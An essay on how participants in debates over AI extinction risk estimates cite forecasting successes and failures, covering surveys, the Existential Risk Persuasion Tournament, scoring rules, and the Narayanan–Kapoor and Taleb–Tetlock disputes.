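# Selective citation of forecasting successes and failures in debates over AI risk estimates

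## AI risk estimates and what counts as a forecasting hit or miss

An AI risk estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or a comparable catastrophe, by some date. Published figures run from far below 1% to above 99%. Nobody can test these estimates directly, so people who argue over them often cite forecasters' records on other questions. They cite forecasts of COVID-19 and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as successes, and forecasts of Brexit, the 2016 US presidential election and the sudden collapse of regimes as failures. They usually choose these examples after learning the outcomes, which makes it hard to say how much the examples show.

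Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of existential risk from AI are guesses. They said a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with the frequency of similar past events, a reliable theory, or personal judgement backed by a track record. Extinction through AI has no similar past events and no such theory, and they saw no reason to think that skill at forecasting elections would carry over to it. A product manager at Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, replied that year by citing forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, the site's combined probability that Russia would invade before 2023 was 34%. It reached 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

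The manager argued that readers learn more from a public probability, revised as news comes in, than from conflicting headlines, and that this is true of AI risk as well as war. The manager did not claim that the war forecast's success proves anyone's AI number right. The exchange did not settle in what sense 34% was a good forecast of a war that began ten weeks later.

### Where the estimates come from

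The best-known estimates come from individuals and are often called "p(doom)". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists others: 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates cover different outcomes. Hubinger meant the death of everyone, Amodei meant a "catastrophic outcome", and some people also count humanity's loss of control over society. The deadline can also change when an estimate is repeated. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which objects that no data support Hubinger's figure,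 quotes his "within the next decade" and then restates it as a risk by 2030. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is making "a wild guess".

Surveys have the advantage of asking many people the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median estimate was 5% for the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI will cause that same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the narrower question should have received the lower estimate. Different people answered the two versions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent, but the same gap had appeared in the 2022 survey.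 Grace and colleagues note that only 15% of the people they contacted took part, and that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among those who did.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and competed for prizes. Hadshar and the institute report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments) gave 0.38%. The tournament counted any fall of the population below 5,000 as extinction. The AI experts' estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.25% to 12%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side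 materially changed the other's views despite months of argument.

More recent figures mostly concern a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, a much lower threshold than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives figures from both a panel of human experts and four leading AI models.

| Who forecast | Outcome | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
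| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Hadshar |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | Hadshar |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | Hadshar |
| 30 AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% | Hadshar |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
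| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing 10% of people, by 2100 | 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing 10% of people, by 2100 | 12.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The drop from 12% to 5% among human experts is weak evidence of a trend because the two groups differ. The panel's estimate also depends heavily on how fast its members assume AI will progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median for 2100 is 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

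### Why people argue from other forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made forecasting accuracy a research subject, dealt with vague predictions by tying each one to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is not wholly satisfactory when the prediction is human extinction. Nobody would be left to score the forecast if it came true, and most of the forecasters will be dead by 2100 even if it does not.

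Researchers have tried indirect ways to assess forecasts of extinction risk from AI. The XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will say. Hadshar cites evidence that people who do well at this also do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades. Superforecasters beat the experts at it mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had talked to each other a lot. Another approach is to ask about smaller harms that can be observed. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. We would learn something from such an event, but how much we would learn about extinction risk is a matter of judgement.

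The remaining record covers unrelated questions, and much of it belongs to superforecasters. Tetlock and his colleagues first identified them in the tournaments of the Good Judgment Project, where volunteers forecast world events. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, describes them as accurate over short time horizons. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts did.

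Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine many people's probabilities on a question into one. Many of the examples in this debate come from these platforms because anyone can see how the combined probability changed from day to day.

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 25 cents implies a probability of roughly 25%. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that these markets became a multi-billion-dollar industry in 2026. Alexander (2026) stresses in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they work only for observable events that let the market pay the winners. A contract on human extinction fails this test because no one would be alive to be paid.

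### How to score a probability

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 25% to each of 40 events and ten of them happen, those forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Calibration is valuable but limited, because someone who knows only that a quarter of the events on a list will happen can give 25% to each and be calibrated without knowing which are more likely.

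Forecasters also earn better Brier scores by telling likely events from unlikely ones. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions, and lower is better. A 25% forecast scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 if the event happens and (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 if it does not. If one of four events forecast at 25% happens, the average score is 0.1875. Forecasts of 50% for all four would have averaged 0.25, and forecasts of 10% would have averaged 0.21. The score is designed so that forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe.

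The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a 25% forecast scores ln 0.25 = −1.39 if the event happens and ln 0.75 = −0.29 if it does not, and scores closer to zero are better. The logarithmic score separates small probabilities much more than the Brier score does when the event happens. If one person gave the event a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of exactly 0% for something that happens scores negative infinity, and the forecaster's average stays at negative infinity however good later forecasts are.

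The penalty for overestimating a small risk is much milder. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. It would take about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead. The numbers are this large partly because the questions differ. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the noise would cancel and around a hundred thousand would be enough, but that is still more than any person will answer. A forecaster with a good general record can therefore still make large errors about very small risks, which are the kind in dispute between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

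### What a single 25% forecast shows

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of a coup in some country this year, meaning that events with this much evidence behind them happen about one time in four. If the coup happens, this may be that one time, so the forecast isn't a miss just because 25% is below one half, and the absence of a coup wouldn't make it right either.

A 25% forecast of a coup that then happened still provides some evidence when compared with a rival forecast. Suppose someone else gave the coup 5%, and an observer initially trusted the two numbers equally. The coup was five times as probable under the first forecast as under the second, so the observer should now put 25/(25 + 5), or 83%, on the first forecaster having had the better number. If there had been no coup, trust in the 25% would have fallen only from 50% to 44%. (The gap between their logarithmic scores after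 the coup is the natural logarithm of five, or 1.61.) Against a rival who had said 60%, the same 25% would look bad. The merit of the 34% forecast for Ukraine likewise depends on what other people were forecasting on the same day. One case is little evidence of general skill, because a person who says 25% about everything would have earned the same credit from the coup.

The same arithmetic applies to AI risk estimates. Someone who today gives equal credence to the XPT's estimates of 3% and 0.38% should, if no extinction has occurred by 2100, give the 3% estimate a credence of 49.3%, a drop of less than one percentage point after more than seventy years.

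### Surprise events, surprise questions and selective citation

The famous cases in this debate are mostly surprise events, which are events that happened after a named benchmark, such as a market price or a platform's combined forecast, had given them a low probability. A surprise question is one whose event a named benchmark gave a low probability at a set date, whether or not the event then happened. If a market prices 100 events at 10% each on 1 January and 12 of them happen during the year, there are 100 surprise questions and 12 surprise events. Anyone can list the surprise questions in January, but the surprise events can be listed only after the outcomes are known. A list of surprise events therefore leaves out false alarms, such as a forecast of 70% for one of the 88 events that didn't happen.

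Any claim that an event was surprising should state the benchmark and the date. Judged by Metaculus forecasts, the invasion of Ukraine was somewhat unexpected as of mid-December 2021 but likely as of 11 February 2022.

Selective citation means citing past forecasts that favour a conclusion and omitting comparable ones that count against it, so whether an example is selective depends on the conclusion. A single question is enough to illustrate how a forecast can move with the news, which is largely how the Metaculus manager used the Ukraine example, but it cannot show that forecasters usually predict wars.

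Selective citation can be deliberate. According to Harford, Roger Babson, one of the first economic forecasters, built his reputation in the early twentieth century by heavily advertising his more successful predictions. People can also admit to being selective. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results, one commenter observed that several forecasters with strong recent records gave higher AI risk estimates than the average superforecaster. The commenter conceded that the sample was tiny and that someone may notice such a pattern because their own estimates are higher.

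People probably cite selectively most often without noticing it. Karger and colleagues suggest that XPT participants kept their views because they were looking for confirming evidence, and that they did so more freely when no embarrassing result was likely soon. Someone who searches this way can cite Ukraine or Brexit in good faith because opposing cases never came to mind.

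## The argument from successes: forecasters have handled unprecedented events before

Molly Hickman is the Metaculus product manager who answered Narayanan and Kapoor with the Ukraine example, which is only one step in the reply. Hickman disclosed the job at the start of *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) and also mentioned having worked for the Forecasting Research Institute. Someone who works for a forecasting platform has an interest in people trusting forecasts, which is a reason to check the argument rather than dismiss it.

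The argument starts from the claim that serious risks often lack a clear reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which a forecaster can take a starting frequency. Hickman uses the example of nuclear war, which he takes from the nuclear policy researcher James Acton. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war and have come close a few other times. Acton compares forecasting their use today to forecasting the 2024 US election from the results of elections before 1804, but he still thinks people should try to forecast it. Governments have to judge and plan for the risk of nuclear escalation whether or not they have good data on it, and Hickman sees no reason why AI should be different.

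Hickman's next example is Ukraine. Besides the Al Jazeera article, Hickman cites *Foreign Policy*, which said in December 2021 that Russia probably wouldn't invade, and President Biden, who called an invasion a "distinct possibility" in late January 2022. Metaculus's rising probability was easier to read than these conflicting signals. Hickman concludes that AI risk is "not so different", because forecasters can likewise revise their numbers as AI systems pass benchmarks, legislatures pass laws or the situation in Taiwan changes.

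Forecasting the war in Ukraine resembles forecasting AI risk in that forecasters revise their estimates as evidence arrives. But forecasters of the war had public evidence that accumulated over weeks, a deadline about a year away, and a precedent in Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine. People disagree about whether AI would give comparable warning. Hickman also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the war. Some questions about AI resolve soon, and if Metaculus is consistently "righter than others" on the pace of AI progress, its users probably understand what drives that progress. This is better evidence than the Ukraine forecasts because it concerns AI, although someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it kills people.

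*Predicting a global catastrophe*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, drew a bolder lesson from the invasion. It used the invasion as a model for an imminent asteroid impact or nuclear war, and concluded that prediction markets are most likely right when they give a catastrophe a high probability. A commenter objected that one example didn't support this conclusion, and suggested also looking at official warnings that proved wrong, such as those about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The post's author replied that the lessons also drew on Chernobyl, COVID-19 and global warming. None of these additional cases was a false alarm.

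### COVID-19 as a credential

The rationalist community has received much of the credit for recognizing the danger of COVID-19 early. It is a loose network around LessWrong whose members try to reason explicitly with probabilities, and many of them worry about AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was early to credit them. On 4 February 2020, he had told a friend that ordinary flu was a much greater risk. By 30 March, in *On “armchair epidemiology”*, he wished he had told her to listen to "contrarian, rationalist nerds and tech tycoons" instead of official sources. He later added several medical experts to the list of people who had been right. If the rationalists had been wrong about everything else in their lives, he wrote in the comments, "being right this one time would more than cancel it out".

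A commenter asked how many equally unreliable-looking people had been wrong. Aaronson agreed that those people earned no credit, but for the ones who were right, he advised multiplying the usual adjustment in trust by a thousand or so. Someone who raises the alarm over every outbreak would also have been right about this one. The stakes of a pandemic are a good reason to care who gives reliable warnings, but they don't make one correct warning a thousand times stronger evidence of skill.

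Early in the pandemic, Metaculus's co-founders Anthony Aguirre and Gregory Laughlin, writing with Gaia Dempsey, a consultant to the site, made a more careful case in *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis*, published in Scientific American. They called the platform's track record "remarkably good" but conceded that few people had predicted the scale of the disruption. They also gave a good reason for citing successes. Everyone remembers the disasters that nobody predicted, but when people heed a warning and avert a disaster, as with the Y2K computer bug, it later looks as if there was never any danger.

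The boldest claim comes from Jacob Falkovich, who wrote in *The Path to Reason* (October 2020) that rationalists "basically got everything about COVID-19 right", months ahead of most officials and journalists. He credited their method of taking the pandemic seriously while it was merely possible, doing the maths on exponential growth and reading the research papers themselves. He ended by telling readers shaken by the pandemic that rationalists had "some more things to tell you". He didn't name them, but earlier in the essay he included AI killing everyone within a decade among the community's strange-sounding beliefs. One reader objected that links to a couple of posts were weak support for so large a claim. Another explicitly made the connection with AI, calling AI risk arguably "another thing we got it right", on the grounds that mainstream figures now discuss it seriously.

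Falkovich himself called the pandemic "a very unusual case", with plenty of data and little trustworthy analysis, and thought explicit reasoning has no such inherent advantage in most other areas. Trustworthy analysis of AI risk is arguably scarce too, but data on extinction are even scarcer.

Some people doubt that rationalists recognised the threat of covid-19 early. In *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early*, a writer using the name Yarrow compared the site's posts with the public record. *The New York Times* reported on 2 February 2020 that many leading experts thought a pandemic likely, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned Americans to prepare on 25 February. The most prominent LessWrong warning appeared on 28 February. The comparison can't include the private conversations that Falkovich says rationalists were having in January. Even so, it is easier to defend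 the claim that rationalists were ahead of most officials than the claim that they were ahead of the experts.

One commenter on Yarrow's post pointed out that Dominic Cummings, then one of the most powerful people in the British government, credited rationalists with persuading him that the UK had to change its COVID-19 policy. Another replied that this showed access to Cummings rather than foresight, since he probably wasn't reading the forums where other people were saying the same things. A third noted that people sometimes use such track records, openly or by implication, to support concern about AI. Falkovich's closing lines fit this description, but Falkovich, Aaronson and the Metaculus founders did not use the pandemic to defend a particular AI risk estimate.

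### Alexander's argument from a long record

The blogger Scott Alexander made a different argument in March 2024, five months before Hickman's. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) relies on Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who win tournaments and take on consulting work, and does not mention COVID-19 or Ukraine.

Alexander imagines that Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. The team is well calibrated, and prediction markets and other good forecasters would independently arrive at a similar number. The number rises and falls with the likelihood of impeachment, and an oil trader who used it would do better over the years than one who guessed. Alexander thinks a number with these properties is best described as the chance of the event. He says anyone with a philosophical objection can call it a "shmrobability", provided they treat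 it exactly as they would a probability. He gives a 20% shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

He grants that AI is harder to forecast, and that people should hold a probability about AI more tentatively than one about impeachment, and that one more tentatively than a weather forecast. But he thinks a probability is still the best way to express a tentative opinion. On his account, somebody who knew nothing would have to say 50%, and nearly everyone goes lower because they know that most technologies don't destroy the world. They then adjust upwards because AI is more likely to do so than most technologies are.

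Samotsvety has a substantial forecasting record. The team quotes Alexander's earlier description of its win in CSET-Foretell, a forecasting competition, with a relative Brier score about twice as good as the runner-up's. Alexander declared on that basis that "the science has spoken" on whom to trust. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, one member, Eli Lifland, also ranked first individually in each of the competition's first two seasons. Contest winners have usually had some luck, but luck alone would seldom produce two first places in a row.

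A tournament score is much stronger evidence of skill than the Ukraine example. Hickman chose the war knowing how it ended, and a mediocre forecaster could have done well on it. A tournament score counts every question the forecaster answered, including the false alarms. Measuring accuracy precisely still takes many questions. If a perfectly calibrated team gives 17% to each of 100 unrelated events, about 17 will happen, give or take 4, so a hundred results aren't enough to distinguish 17% from 20%.

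The war does have the advantage of being the kind of question at issue, because pundits disagreed and the stakes were high. A good average over hundreds of questions could hide poor results on the few that broke with the past. Samotsvety's record also contains nothing about the year 2100, because a question enters the average only once it has resolved. The 17% in Alexander's essay stands for a kind of forecast that people have checked many times, but the 20% is his own estimate on a kind of question that nobody has ever scored.

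### The inference, step by step

Put together, the argument from successes has three premises:

1. Some forecasters did well on surprise events such as COVID-19 and the invasion of Ukraine, and this shows skill at judging novel situations. Yarrow denies the success in the case of LessWrong and COVID-19. Critics who cite Brexit, the 2016 US election and regime collapses offer counterexamples to the skill. The objection that people choose their examples after learning the outcomes applies here too, since a few chosen successes could be luck.
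2. The skill is general, so it extends from wars and epidemics to a technology that doesn't exist yet and to dates decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this premise.
3. Forecasters who have the skill apply it when they estimate AI risk, and their estimates agree closely enough to be useful. Disagreement among good forecasters counts against this, as do disputes over individual records, such as the one Ben Garfinkel opened in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* about Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent rationalist to warn of AI catastrophe.

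If all three premises hold, AI risk estimates from these forecasters deserve weight. Alexander's version replaces the first premise with calibration over many questions, which is easier to establish. But it then needs a stronger second premise, because most of those questions weren't surprising.

The third premise gets less attention than it should. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe happens before sufficiently advanced AI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together people concerned about AI and sceptics. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. A takeover need not be an existential catastrophe, but that is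 unlikely to explain why Samotsvety's estimate is about two hundred times the sceptics'. The argument from successes supports the 0.12% estimate as much as the 25% one, so someone who accepts that forecasting skill is real and general still has to decide which skilled forecasters to believe.

A newer version of the argument relies on forecasts about AI itself, so it assumes less about whether forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Dylan Matthews recalls that he attended a conference in 2015, found it preoccupied with AI risk and wrote a sceptical article for Vox. Matthews, who now works for a funder whose grantmaking he once covered as a journalist, says he was wrong and now puts far more trust in the people who predicted transformative AI back then. He cites the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts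 for 2025 were very accurate except that they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment for 2026. Investment that year is now on track to reach $650–700 billion.

These forecasts are about AI, so the argument from them relies less on the premise that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. They also shift credit away from superforecasters, who, Todd found, underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts did. But the successes concern AI's capabilities and the money invested in it, and Matthews doesn't claim that they vindicate anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. He concludes that he should hear such forecasters out, and he mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong.

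### Defenders who claim less

Aaronson, in *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now* (2025), likewise credits rationalists with having seen early how much AI would matter, but does not credit them on COVID-19. Despite his trust in them, he has not adopted their numbers. In *On being wrong about AI*, he gives a 2% chance of AI destroying all humans, against the 10% to 95% he attributes to the "doomers". He chose 2%, half in jest, by taking the geometric mean of the 50% his rationalist friends might consider sane and the 0.1% his other friends might. His main point was that people are too confident they know what would count as AI doom.

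The most modest defence, which needs none of the three premises, is that numbers communicate better than words. Alexander observes that "very unlikely" could describe people reaching Pluto by 2050 or reaching the Andromeda galaxy, and that a space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance of a Mars landing than for a 25% chance. Hickman says the exact distribution of p(doom) forecasts matters less to policymakers than the precursors to catastrophe that forecasters identify while making them.

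Hickman illustrates the point with two people. One puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The other puts these at 10% and 80%. If the attack happens, the first person moves to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%, which shows how different their expectations were. But the first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, already implies a total risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. To be consistent, the estimate could rise to one in 10,000 at most after the attack. Nobody could have found this mistake if the two people had said only "negligible" and "serious" instead of giving numbers.

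## The argument from failures: forecasters miss when events break with the past

Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which works as long as the future resembles the past. On most questions about world events it does. Governments survive the year and borders stay where they are, so a forecaster who leans towards no change will usually be right. If the status quo holds on 95 of 100 questions, a forecaster who gives change a 5% chance every time gets an average Brier score of 0.0475. That score looks excellent, even though the forecaster had no idea which five questions would break the pattern.

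Critics of AI risk estimates can argue that forecasters did badly on Brexit, Donald Trump's election in 2016 and the sudden falls of Kabul and Damascus because these events broke with the past, which had stopped being a guide. An AI catastrophe would be a sharper break than any of these. On this view, a few misses on such events are better evidence about AI forecasts than hundreds of correct forecasts on ordinary questions.

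A good average record can hide failures on events that break with the past, but in each of these misses the forecasters' mistake, if it was one, was to give a drastic change too low a probability. Forecasters who habitually do that would presumably underestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe too. To use the misses against high estimates, a critic has to claim that forecasters both overestimate and underestimate the probability of such breaks, and a list of underestimates can't establish that.

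Hardly anyone seems to have made this argument in print against AI risk estimates. The closest example is a 2021 episode of the podcast We Are Not Saved, which used the fall of Kabul to argue against superforecasting in general. The US-backed government lasted nine days after it lost its first provincial capital, while the one the Soviets left behind had lasted over three years. The host could find no superforecasts of how long the US-backed government would survive, and concluded that superforecasters had either made none or hidden wrong ones. The lack of a forecast doesn't show that forecasters were wrong, though it may be fair to criticize their choice of questions. Forecasters did address the fall of Assad's government in Syria. On Metaculus' *Will Bashar al-Assad be President of Syria on December 31, 2024* (2024), 29 forecasters gave a combined 70% chance that he would be, days before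 he fled, which left a 30% chance that he would be gone.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's structural argument

Published arguments against AI risk estimates mostly do not rely on famous forecasting failures. Narayanan and Kapoor's July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is based instead on claims about what kind of event AI extinction would be.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat resemblance to past cases as a spectrum. One coin toss is almost exactly like another. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for selling insurance. Choosing comparison cases is harder in geopolitics. In an example they take from Tetlock, no country had left the eurozone as of 2015, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international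 agreement or a forced currency conversion. Tetlock thinks this method helps even with the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that track records are "invaluable" in geopolitics, but they place AI extinction far beyond anything Tetlock discusses. Their conclusion would therefore stand even if forecasters had predicted both Brexit and the fall of Damascus.

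The reference classes that people have proposed for human extinction from AI include animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of them bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no theory from which to estimate the risk, as there is for asteroids. Scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI assumes that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and the approach leaves out loss of control.

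Track records are the remaining possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would take the announcement seriously. The example is persuasive partly because this forecaster gives no reasons, whereas XPT participants wrote theirs down. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at those rationales and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, and no quantitative models of the catastrophe.

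They also apply their standard specifically to governments, which they think shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies or academics using the numbers. They also support forecasts of AI milestones if the milestones are meaningful. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the number but thought it gave policymakers very little information, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

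Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly proposes testing an estimate by whether real-world evidence could correct it. If an epidemiologist in early 2020 had put the death rate among infected people at 10% instead of 1%, hospital data would have exposed the mistake. No comparable data can check someone who raises their p(doom) from 5% to 7.5% by imagining a different route to disaster. Other writers cite COVID-19 as evidence that forecasters are credible, but *Not Even Wrong* uses it to show that AI risk estimates lack this kind of check.

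The essay also responds to Alexander's "shmrobability" by arguing that if the number is a rough heuristic, people should stop multiplying it by the value of humanity's future, and if it is a serious input to policy, it has to meet the standards for such inputs.

Cosmos Institute borrows from the philosopher Alan Hájek the point that any one-off event belongs to many classes, each suggesting a different probability. This is equally true of a ceasefire, but people trust ceasefire forecasts because they can score hundreds of similar ones. The objection therefore depends on whether skill at those forecasts carries over to AI. The essay claims that such skill tells us nothing about AI forecasts, which seems too strong. A forecaster who looks for opposing evidence and combines probabilities correctly when forecasting elections can presumably do the same for AI, so the record should count for something,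 though nobody knows how much.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves assume that some forecasting skill carries over from other subjects to AI risk. They say that if policymakers must use any estimates, the superforecasters' are preferable to the AI experts', because past research on other subjects found that trained forecasters do better than domain experts. They add that even the superforecasters' numbers may be vast overestimates.

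The essay is also stricter with high estimates than with low ones. It argues that estimates may be inflated because people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. A footnote sets aside the reasons for underestimation, on the grounds that those who want restrictive policies bear the burden of proof. This is a defensible rule about who has to justify a law, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate. One reader commented that uncertainty applies in both directions. The essay says nobody can estimate the risk reliably, but also that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

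### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme events

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, objects to forecasting tournaments on mathematical grounds. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) called superforecasting a "masquerade". Its main example was pandemics, whose death tolls are fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous pandemics account for most of the deaths.

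Forecasters answering a tournament question estimate P(X > K), the probability that the death toll X of a pandemic or war exceeds some threshold K. Somebody preparing for the disaster also needs to know how far above K the toll might go. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, show that the expected toll from events above K is K × P(X > K) plus the area under the curve P(X > x) for all x above K.

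With fat tails the second term can swamp the first. In the standard case, P(X > x) falls in proportion to x^(−α), and a smaller α means a fatter tail. The expected toll is then α/(α − 1) times the first term, as long as α is above 1. Take a 1% chance of more than a million deaths, which makes the first term 10,000. If α is 3, the expected toll is 15,000. If α is 1.1, it is 110,000, so a forecaster who is exactly right about the 1% may still have no idea how bad the problem is. When α is 1 or less the sum is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues put both pandemics and wars in that range. (No real toll can exceed the world's population, so in practice this means that the largest possible disasters dominate the calculation.)

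Collecting more observations is a poor remedy. Taleb and colleagues calculate that for a distribution with a tail exponent (α) of about 1.13, an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. A good forecasting record can even mislead. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, warned that under some distributions a record of yes-or-no forecasts is likely to be a "reverse indicator". Someone who bets against a crash every month will win nearly every time until a crash ruins them. The 2023 paper notes that the hedge funds with the best track records were the most vulnerable in 2008.

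The objection about severity is weaker against AI risk estimates than against forecasts of wars. Extinction does not vary in severity, and a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity can kill at most ten times as many people as that threshold. The scarcity of observations is the bigger problem for AI risk estimates.

In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the tournaments were designed to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon and were neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, not to measure extreme risks. They separated two tasks, telling real threats from false ones and deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. In their illustration, to catch 84% of the events that happen, superforecasters must accept false alarms on 50% of those that don't, while ordinary forecasters must accept them on 67%. Superforecasting improves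 that trade-off, and Taleb's advice is about which point on it to choose.

They then conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the gains from superforecasting methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events". Nobody had tested the methods on such events, and neither side knew how rare an event had to be before the gains disappeared. Later that year the XPT, which Tetlock helped to organise, asked superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of such events. By Tetlock's own account, then, superforecasters' record is much weaker support for their estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction than for an estimate of a 30% chance of a coup.

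Tetlock and colleagues asked Taleb's group to concede in return that precaution requires some judgement of probability. Societies can't guard against every imaginable disaster, and without such a judgement, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb's group limits its precautionary advice to systemic risks that multiply as they spread, as a contagious disease does, but somebody still has to judge which worst-case stories are plausible enough to act on. The Cosmos Institute remarks that governments fund pandemic preparedness without a headline probability, but that also requires judging pandemics likely enough to prepare for.

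The two sides also disagreed about whether better probabilities help anyone, and each picked a revision of the size that suited its case. Tetlock and colleagues asked what a prudent US president would have done if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10% in autumn 2019. Taleb and colleagues asked whether moving the chance of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision.

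Neither camp was consistent about track records. Tetlock and colleagues pointed out that *The Black Swan* had praised Tetlock's earlier tournaments, which showed that political experts were badly calibrated. Those tournaments also used Brier scores, the method Taleb later rejected when it showed skill. The 2023 paper doesn't answer this point. Tetlock and colleagues also challenged Taleb to publish the results of his investment strategies. Taleb and colleagues replied that a single track record is no better than an anecdote, but then asked why superforecasters aren't rich if they are so good.

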